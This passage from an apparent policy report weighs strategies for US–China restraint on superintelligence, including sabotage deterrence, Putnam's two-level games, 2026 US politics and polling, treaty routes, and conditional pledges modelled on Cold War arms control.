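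Vague limits seem less suitable for AI. Pilots who fly too close to a border can turn back, and both sides know roughly where the border is, but a laboratory that produces an unexpectedly capable model may not realise that its rival thinks it has crossed a line. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating computing power, even though this would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. These limits are close to those that treaties might set anyway, so an agreement could give a threat the clear line it otherwise lacks.

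### Would the threat encourage secrecy or a rush?

A country that fears sabotage can hide its project, protect it or try to finish first. In an earlier critique of MAIM, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that whoever reached superintelligence quickly enough could then block any attack. Arnold describes how this could escalate, because each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to success and so wants to attack first.

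Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting a project from sabotage would be slow and expensive, and would divert resources from research. If a rival did it anyway and refused to negotiate, others would have good evidence of its intentions, although a company may also improve its security to keep out criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so they are asking for projects that are safe from thieves but open to sabotage by a foreign government, which would be difficult to achieve.

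Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, a government could threaten only open military attack. A mistake about what was happening in one building could then start a nuclear war.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes give the critics some support. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a secret, much more determined effort to build a bomb. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. These were responses to actual attacks, so a threat that nobody carried out might do less damage.

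### Which premises matter most

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the published arguments and reduces MAIM to three premises: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence, that it would then disrupt the American project enough to delay it by at least six months, and that America would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70%, and each of the others about 60% if the earlier ones hold. Multiplied together, these probabilities give about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development. The other probabilities below follow from the same estimates.

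| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not seriously disrupt the American project | 28% |
| China disrupts the project and America does not back down | 17% |
| China disrupts the project and America backs down | 25% |

The estimates in the table are one researcher's judgements. On those estimates, the threat would be a gamble, because it would lead to restraint only somewhat more often than to a confrontation in which neither side gave way. Not every such confrontation would become a war. A slowdown imposed on America wouldn't necessarily bind China, but Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to agree.

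Critics of deterrence by sabotage dispute different parts of the argument. Mazarr mainly doubts that any single advance would give one country lasting dominance. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might fear escalation more than American superintelligence, which would make it less willing to sabotage an American project. Abecassis argues that sabotage only delays a project. If America can rebuild, it has less reason to back down when threatened.

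The first premise also requires AI to advance at a moderate speed. If it advances very fast, China may notice too late. If it advances slowly, China may keep up by copying or stealing American models, in which case it would have no reason to attack. MAIM works best when a dangerous lead takes months or a few years to develop.

The country that is ahead may be more likely to attack than the one that is behind. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that war is unlikely overall, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival's. The United States might therefore use MAIM to justify stopping China from catching up, which China would be unlikely to see as mutual restraint.

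### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. He argues that peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. He proposes instead a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would exchange promises with China not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and become better able to survive attacks and accidents.

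The plan centres on resilience. America would protect its data centres and make society in general safer, for example by strengthening hospitals, power networks and other essential services against AI-assisted attacks. Better intelligence would show which AI abilities were advancing fastest and help identify who was responsible for an attack.

The strategy rests on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will come gradually and unevenly. He expects separate dangers to accumulate before any general shift in power. In February 2026 he warned that the first, including AI systems causing harm on their own, might appear within months. The Hugging Face break-in that summer fits his forecast. But small accidents could also come before a sudden advance, so the break-in is weak evidence that progress will stay gradual.

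If a single breakthrough did put one country far ahead, the plan could fail badly. The follower would have promised not to attack, and the leader would have protected its data centres so well that an attack would probably fail. A follower that foresaw this might break its promise early, while sabotage could still work. Mazarr acknowledges that a clear threshold would change how both sides saw the competition, but he still expects the promises and resilience to absorb some of the shock.

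Even if he is right about gradual progress, both countries would go on building powerful AI under his plan. They would only hold back from attacking each other, and America would also restrain its use of the AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say explicitly in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that their similar plan doesn't try to limit the pace of AI. Such plans could make a race less likely to end in war, but could do much less about the risk of losing control of the AI.

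### Can threats and cooperation work together?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think threats of sabotage might lead to restraint, since deterrence could gain time for states to cooperate on making AI safer. They expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to illustrate the benefit of deterrence and cooperation. They first account for the dangers of a race and for doubts that the winner would dominate. Joint restraint is then worth 3 points to each side, the same as racing while the rival holds back. A joint race is worth 1 to each side, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. With these payoffs, restraint is never better than racing, and equals it only if the rival is certain to hold back. When they add deterrence and cooperation, they raise the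 value of joint restraint to 5. Holding back is then better if the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in three. This report calculated that threshold from their points, which they present only as a rough illustration.

But they also warn that threats could create enough hostility to prevent most cooperation, and that governments might even train AI systems to seek power over rivals, which could make those systems harder to control. They conclude that international cooperation is clearly worth pursuing, but leave open whether deterrence is.

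### The missiles that came before a treaty

The strongest Cold War example of pressure followed by arms control is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, while offering to negotiate limits. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles.

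The pressure seemed to fail at first, when Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and let each side carry out inspections on the other's territory.

Historians disagree about what the pressure contributed. Those who credit it say that Moscow would not have given up the SS-20 if the United States had had no missiles to remove in exchange. Gorbachev later described the American missiles as a pistol held to his country's head. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that "peace through strength" did not explain the treaty. He gave more weight to Moscow's new ideas about security, some of which had come from Western peace researchers and Social Democrats. The change of leader mattered,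 since Gorbachev's predecessors had faced much the same pressure without agreeing to Reagan's proposal.

They also disagree about how dangerous the pressure was. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack.

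The missiles probably gave Gorbachev something to bargain for, but did not by themselves make Soviet leaders willing to bargain. NATO could also withdraw and destroy them while Soviet inspectors watched. A government has no similar way to prove that it has given up the ability to sabotage a data centre, since it may have kept its plans and secret access. Threats of sabotage are therefore much harder to trade away.

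### Making the threat depend on the agreement

Threats seem more likely to hinder an agreement if they come first. A government would be foolish to give the locations and floor plans of its data centres to a state that had just threatened to sabotage them. Inspections would then be harder to arrange just when both sides needed them most.

A threat of sabotage could do more good as a fallback within an agreement. The two governments might promise never to attack sites that they had declared and opened to inspection, but make no such promise about large hidden ones. Declaring a data centre would then make it safer, which would reverse the usual incentive to hide it. This arrangement would combine Mazarr's promise not to attack, offered as a reward for openness, with Hendrycks and Khoja's threat, applied mainly to cheating.

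This arrangement would still need rules for mistaken accusations. A suspected site could turn out to be an ordinary factory, or a military computer centre unrelated to superintelligence. The accusing government should first have to present its evidence privately, request an inspection and allow a fixed time for a reply. If that government still had time to catch up, restarting its own development would be a safer next step than sabotage. An explicit threat of attack would add little, because both governments already know that a frightened nuclear power might use force.

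## Consent at home and support from other countries

Two leaders could agree on every term of a pause and still fail to carry it out because legislators, agencies or companies at home refused to go along. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes this as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains at the same time with a foreign counterpart and with people at home who can block the result.

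### How a weak position at home can help or hurt

A country's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that would win enough support at home. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a reciprocal delay, in which each has to wait after its AI passes a dangerous threshold. China wants a wait of at least three months and the American president would accept up to nine, so both would accept any wait from three to nine months. If Congress will approve no more than five, the president can truthfully say that it would reject a longer wait, and America gets a better deal. If Congress will approve no more than two, no deal is possible, because China wants at least three.

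American negotiators have used this kind of weakness before. During talks on the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam notes that dictatorships can't use the tactic as easily, because foreigners doubt that anyone at home could block a deal.

A narrow mandate also makes a government's promises less reliable. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks a promise because it can't win approval at home. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A suspicious rival may not be able to tell involuntary defection from bad faith.

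Divisions within a government can make an international deal easier to reach. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Both kept their word. Putnam found that a minority in each government had already wanted these policies and used foreign pressure to overcome their colleagues' opposition. Foreign pressure could help supporters of AI restraint in the same way, but only if some officials in both governments already wanted it.

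Putnam also shows this with arithmetic that applies to AI. Suppose 45% of legislators want a cap on training and would rather have no deal than a cap on chip production. Another 45% have the opposite preference, and 10% would accept either. Each cap would then get 55% of the vote, enough for a simple majority, so negotiators could pick the one their rival preferred. But a treaty needs two thirds of the US Senate, so the same split there would defeat both.

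### Washington after the midterms

Trump could open negotiations on restraint at any time, but he has refused to slow down. From January 2027 he will also face an opposition Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators. He expects Congress to pass a strong AI law early in 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, because Trump can veto a bill, most bills need 60 Senate votes, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. That caution seems justified, since overriding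 a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Hearings are more certain, because Democrats will control the committees and can demand documents and testimony about AI incidents.

The new majority may make some deals with China harder. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times says Democrats are signalling that they will press for strict controls on advanced chips. A deal that offered China chips in return would therefore probably lose the support of many of the legislators who care most about AI safety. Offering tariff relief might lose fewer votes, though it has opponents too.

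Trump's officials are divided over chip sales to China. Treasury Secretary Bessent, Secretary of State Rubio and Trade Representative Greer want tighter controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thinks sales could give Washington leverage by making China dependent on American suppliers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said Trump had approved action three times while Lutnick stalled. When the Commerce Department finally issued the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. Commerce is still responsible for enforcing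 the rule.

An agreement on superintelligence could stall if a president signed it in good faith but left it to a department that disliked it. Beijing would see only that America had not done what it promised. Negotiators should therefore ask which agency will carry out each term and whether its head supports the deal.

AI companies are also divided. Some of their leaders have called for a slower pace, and more than a thousand of their employees have asked for the tools to make a slowdown possible. But Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China win. It raised more than $125 million in a year, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Hashim reports that in November the fund lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups that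 favour safety rules did well.

Investors could be a bigger obstacle than campaign money. In November a spying scandal at Nvidia helped take nearly $1 trillion off the value of large technology companies in one day, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this got Trump's attention. Investors have paid for data centres because they expect ever stronger models, so a sudden cap on training might cause another steep fall in share prices. A limit announced well in advance would give them time to adjust.

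### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. The table gives three recent results, from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). The last two Quinnipiac percentages come from Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

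| Poll | Who answered | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | How fast AI is developing | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | What American companies should do about powerful AI systems | 30% stop until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down for the same purpose, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
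| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether companies should build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |

The answers change when a question mentions China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation, yet 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. A Politico poll found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a survey of 2,051 adults, who wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it but also wanted America to develop it faster than China.

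In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), more Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%) said being the AI leader was important. In an AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans and three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast.

These polls are weak evidence about public support for mutual restraint, because slowing down alone is a different choice from slowing down together. An agreement that also stopped China would remove the main objection to a slowdown, but only for people who believed China would comply. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people support a limit on both countries with foreign inspectors at American data centres, and whether they would still support it if inspectors might miss some cheating.

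Public support may also be too shallow to decide a vote in Congress. Hashim thinks AI did not decide many people's votes in November, except in some local races and ballot measures, many of them about data centres. Putnam expects those with the most to gain or lose from an agreement to have the most influence on whether it passes. For a limit on training, these would be AI companies, chipmakers and their investors.

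### Treaty, law or executive agreement

An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty, and may have to make concessions to them as well as to the other country. In April 2010 Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Many Republican senators worried that America's remaining weapons were ageing, so Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty that December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour.

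The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did much worse. President Clinton signed it in 1996, but he had not built enough support when Republican leaders scheduled a vote at short notice. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests, or that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The United States still continued its own halt to nuclear tests for more than two decades, but other countries had no legal promise that it would.

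A president can avoid a Senate vote by signing an executive agreement, but a 1961 law requires either a treaty or further legislation for any commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament. An executive agreement would also give the president no new power over private companies, which could go to court to challenge an order to stop training. President Nixon took a middle route in 1972, when he asked both chambers of Congress to approve his five-year freeze on missile launchers by ordinary legislation.

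| Route | Approval needed | Republican senators needed if 56 Democrats agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | 11 | A third of the senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by law | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | 4 | A later Congress can repeal it |
| Executive agreement alone | The president | None | The next president can drop it, and companies may resist it |

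The best legal form depends on the commitment. An executive agreement is probably enough for exchanging warnings or test results, while a cap on training would need a law. A treaty would reassure Beijing most, although presidents have withdrawn from treaties too. Trump might find 11 Republican votes more easily than a Democratic president would, because senators from his own party would risk less by supporting him. He could also bring senators into the talks early. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany to help explain to the chancellor what Congress would accept.

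### Who has to agree in China

Xi and the Communist Party's top leadership would make China's final decision on a limit on superintelligence, but several bodies would shape it. The planning commission and the industry ministry promote AI, the internet regulator reviews models before public release, and the state security ministry watches for foreign threats. A Party commission created in 2023 oversees science and technology. Experts occasionally brief the leaders directly. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning did so at a Politburo session in April 2025, where Xi called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Outsiders know very little about how these people would weigh a limit.

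The Los Angeles Times reports that China says it doesn't want an all-powerful general superintelligence, only specialised systems that make industries more productive. If that is true, Beijing would give up little by accepting a ban, and American negotiators could reasonably ask it to put the position in writing. But a country that is behind in AI has a reason to say this whether or not it is true.

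Experts' views are easier to find. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank widely reported to have ties to the state security ministry. The essay warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and says that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules. Such essays help shape the debate in China, but they are not official policy, and experts who disagree with the leadership may not publish.

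Chinese companies have conflicting interests. Developers such as DeepSeek would benefit from more American chips, while Huawei sells more of its own when American chips are scarce. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but these did not limit how capable their models could become. Local governments want the investment and prestige from data centres, and have competed for them so eagerly that in July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI and computing power. Provincial officials might therefore hide a data centre that an agreement required them to declare, or delay reporting it, even if Beijing meant to comply.

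There is little evidence on Chinese public opinion about superintelligence. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people's views on AI products are a poor guide to their views on superintelligence. Public enthusiasm for AI could make a pause somewhat harder to explain, though Chinese leaders would not face an election over it.

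American negotiators could easily misread all this. Putnam found that the governments at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics, although most of them were open democracies. China seems to follow the divisions in Washington closely. An economist quoted in The Straits Times advises Xi's team to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. That could help Beijing in the short run, but a deal that depended on one faction in Washington might not last once that faction lost influence.

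### What other countries can add or block

The countries that supply the chip industry have the most influence. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could refuse to supply a country that broke an agreement, and their companies' records could help inspectors trace chips. They could also undermine an agreement by selling to anyone outside it. Their cooperation would be expensive. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, so the Dutch government might want compensation.

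Countries that host data centres also matter, because a company can rent computing power abroad. The US government singled out five of them, including Singapore and Malaysia, in the November chip rule because it thinks chips there are unusually likely to reach forbidden users. If these countries required data centres to identify their customers, a secret project would have fewer places to run undetected. Their governments may resent doing this for an agreement they did not help write.

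America's allies might object to restraint itself. The Los Angeles Times expected Japan, India and Australia to press Trump to stand firm against Beijing when they met in November. These governments would worry that he might trade away their security or leave China stronger in their region. Washington would need to consult them before making an offer, and could promise them access to inspection results.

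Russia has too few advanced chips to build superintelligence soon, but it could host a hidden project, sabotage foreign data centres or veto action in the UN Security Council. Its nuclear forces also give it a reason to fear an American breakthrough. Trump planned a three-way summit with Xi and Putin in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear arms reduction and the war in Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*. If such meetings continue, they could also cover AI. But including Russia from the start would let it hold up a deal that the United States and China wanted.

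### Pledges that wait for others

A government that is afraid to go first can make a conditional pledge, which takes effect only when enough others have joined. Suppose the United States and China can each sign a pledge to pause that takes effect only if both sign. In Gan's example, joint restraint is worth 2.5 and a joint race 1.0. If China doesn't sign, the United States loses nothing by signing, because both countries go on racing. If China does sign, the United States gets 2.5 instead of 1.0. So signing is safe even for a government that doesn't trust its rival.

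But the pledge doesn't solve the problem of cheating. Once it takes effect, a successful breakout is again worth 3.2, so the two countries still need inspections. A government that planned to cheat would also be happy to sign, so the other country would learn little about its intentions from its signature.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a pledge ever takes effect. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, and it came into force on schedule in 1989. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list, so any one of them can block it. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force. An agreement on superintelligence can't avoid giving the United States and China this power, but no other country needs to have it.

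Middle powers could set a lower threshold for steps that are useful without the two leading countries. For example, ten countries with large data centres might agree to register the centres' biggest customers once seven of the ten had signed. In 2025 the campaigners Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and colleagues went further, proposing that middle powers form a coalition against superintelligence and use trade restrictions to press others to join. The coalition's influence would depend on its size, so early members would need some assurance that more would follow. They would also risk American or Chinese retaliation. Plan A and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted start with the United States and China instead.

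Bessent argues that America can't pause because China won't. He could turn this into a conditional pledge just by stating that America would pause if China did and if inspectors could confirm it. Beijing would then have to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer.

### The Baruch Plan and the campaign named after it

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to control nuclear weapons to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

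The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and work out controls afterwards, with the veto intact. Moscow also objected to letting foreign inspectors roam its territory. In July America carried out two nuclear tests in the Pacific, which probably made agreement harder. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so better terms might not have changed his mind.

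An AI agreement could fail over the same question of who must act first. If America kept its most powerful systems running until inspectors had finished their work in China, it would be offering Beijing much the same deal that Stalin turned down. The two governments could instead declare and shut down matching groups of data centres in stages. Scher and colleagues would give both countries a veto, which avoids the quarrel over vetoes but would let each country block the other's attempts to enforce the treaty.

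The activist Rufo Guerreschi founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. It wants Trump and Xi to lead a treaty that prevents both superintelligence and excessive concentration of power. Guerreschi thinks success depends on Trump, because Xi has often called for global AI rules. The campaign therefore tries to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman and the strategist Steve Bannon. With $60,000 and volunteers' time, it wrote a memo of more than 350 pages on how to approach them, recruited ten organisations and over 40 advisers, and made a "persuasion tour" of the United States in October 2025.

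There is some evidence that advisers can change Trump's decisions on AI. Ferguson cites a report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, got him to postpone the May order on testing models. Bannon helped defeat an attempt to ban state AI laws, and Bessent eventually got his chip rule. But these people had official positions, personal access or a large following, and they wanted much smaller changes than a treaty.

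The campaign's assumption about Xi is also doubtful, since asking for global rules does not mean he would agree to stop. Guerreschi says that 77% of American voters support a strong international AI treaty, but gives neither a source nor the wording of the question. The achievements he lists so far are documents, meetings and recruits. Better evidence of success would be an adviser who publicly backed a treaty after opposing one, or an official who asked the campaign for draft terms. The attempt may still be worthwhile at this price, but Trump's refusal in September to slow AI development suggests it had not worked by then.

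### Telling a new position from new wording

Organisers who want restraint can easily mistake friendlier language for progress. Putnam, discussing the Bonn agreement, notes that politicians can say different things to different audiences, but "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't". Several events of 2026 can be judged the same way, by whether anything changed in practice.

| Event | What changed in practice | How to read it |
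|---|---|---|
| The White House renamed AI "super intelligence" in its talks with China | Nothing | New wording |
| Trump approved curbs on chip sales three times | Nothing, until Commerce issued a rule | A decision that officials had not carried out |
| Commerce issued the November chip rule | Exporters need new licences | A real change, if Commerce enforces it |
| About twenty technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures with Trump in September | Outside evaluators may test more models | Unclear until a bad result delays a release |

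Organisers should also compare each government's own statements. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology where it was and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's own remarks at the White House were about human control.

A real move towards restraint would require someone to give something up. In Washington, the president might order a named agency to prepare limits on training by a fixed date, or ask Congress for money to pay inspectors. Complaints from companies that expected to lose business would be a good sign. In Beijing, a binding rule from the internet regulator or a lower target for computing power in an official plan would be much stronger evidence than a foreign ministry statement. In either country, the clearest sign would be the government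 stopping a large training run that a company had planned.
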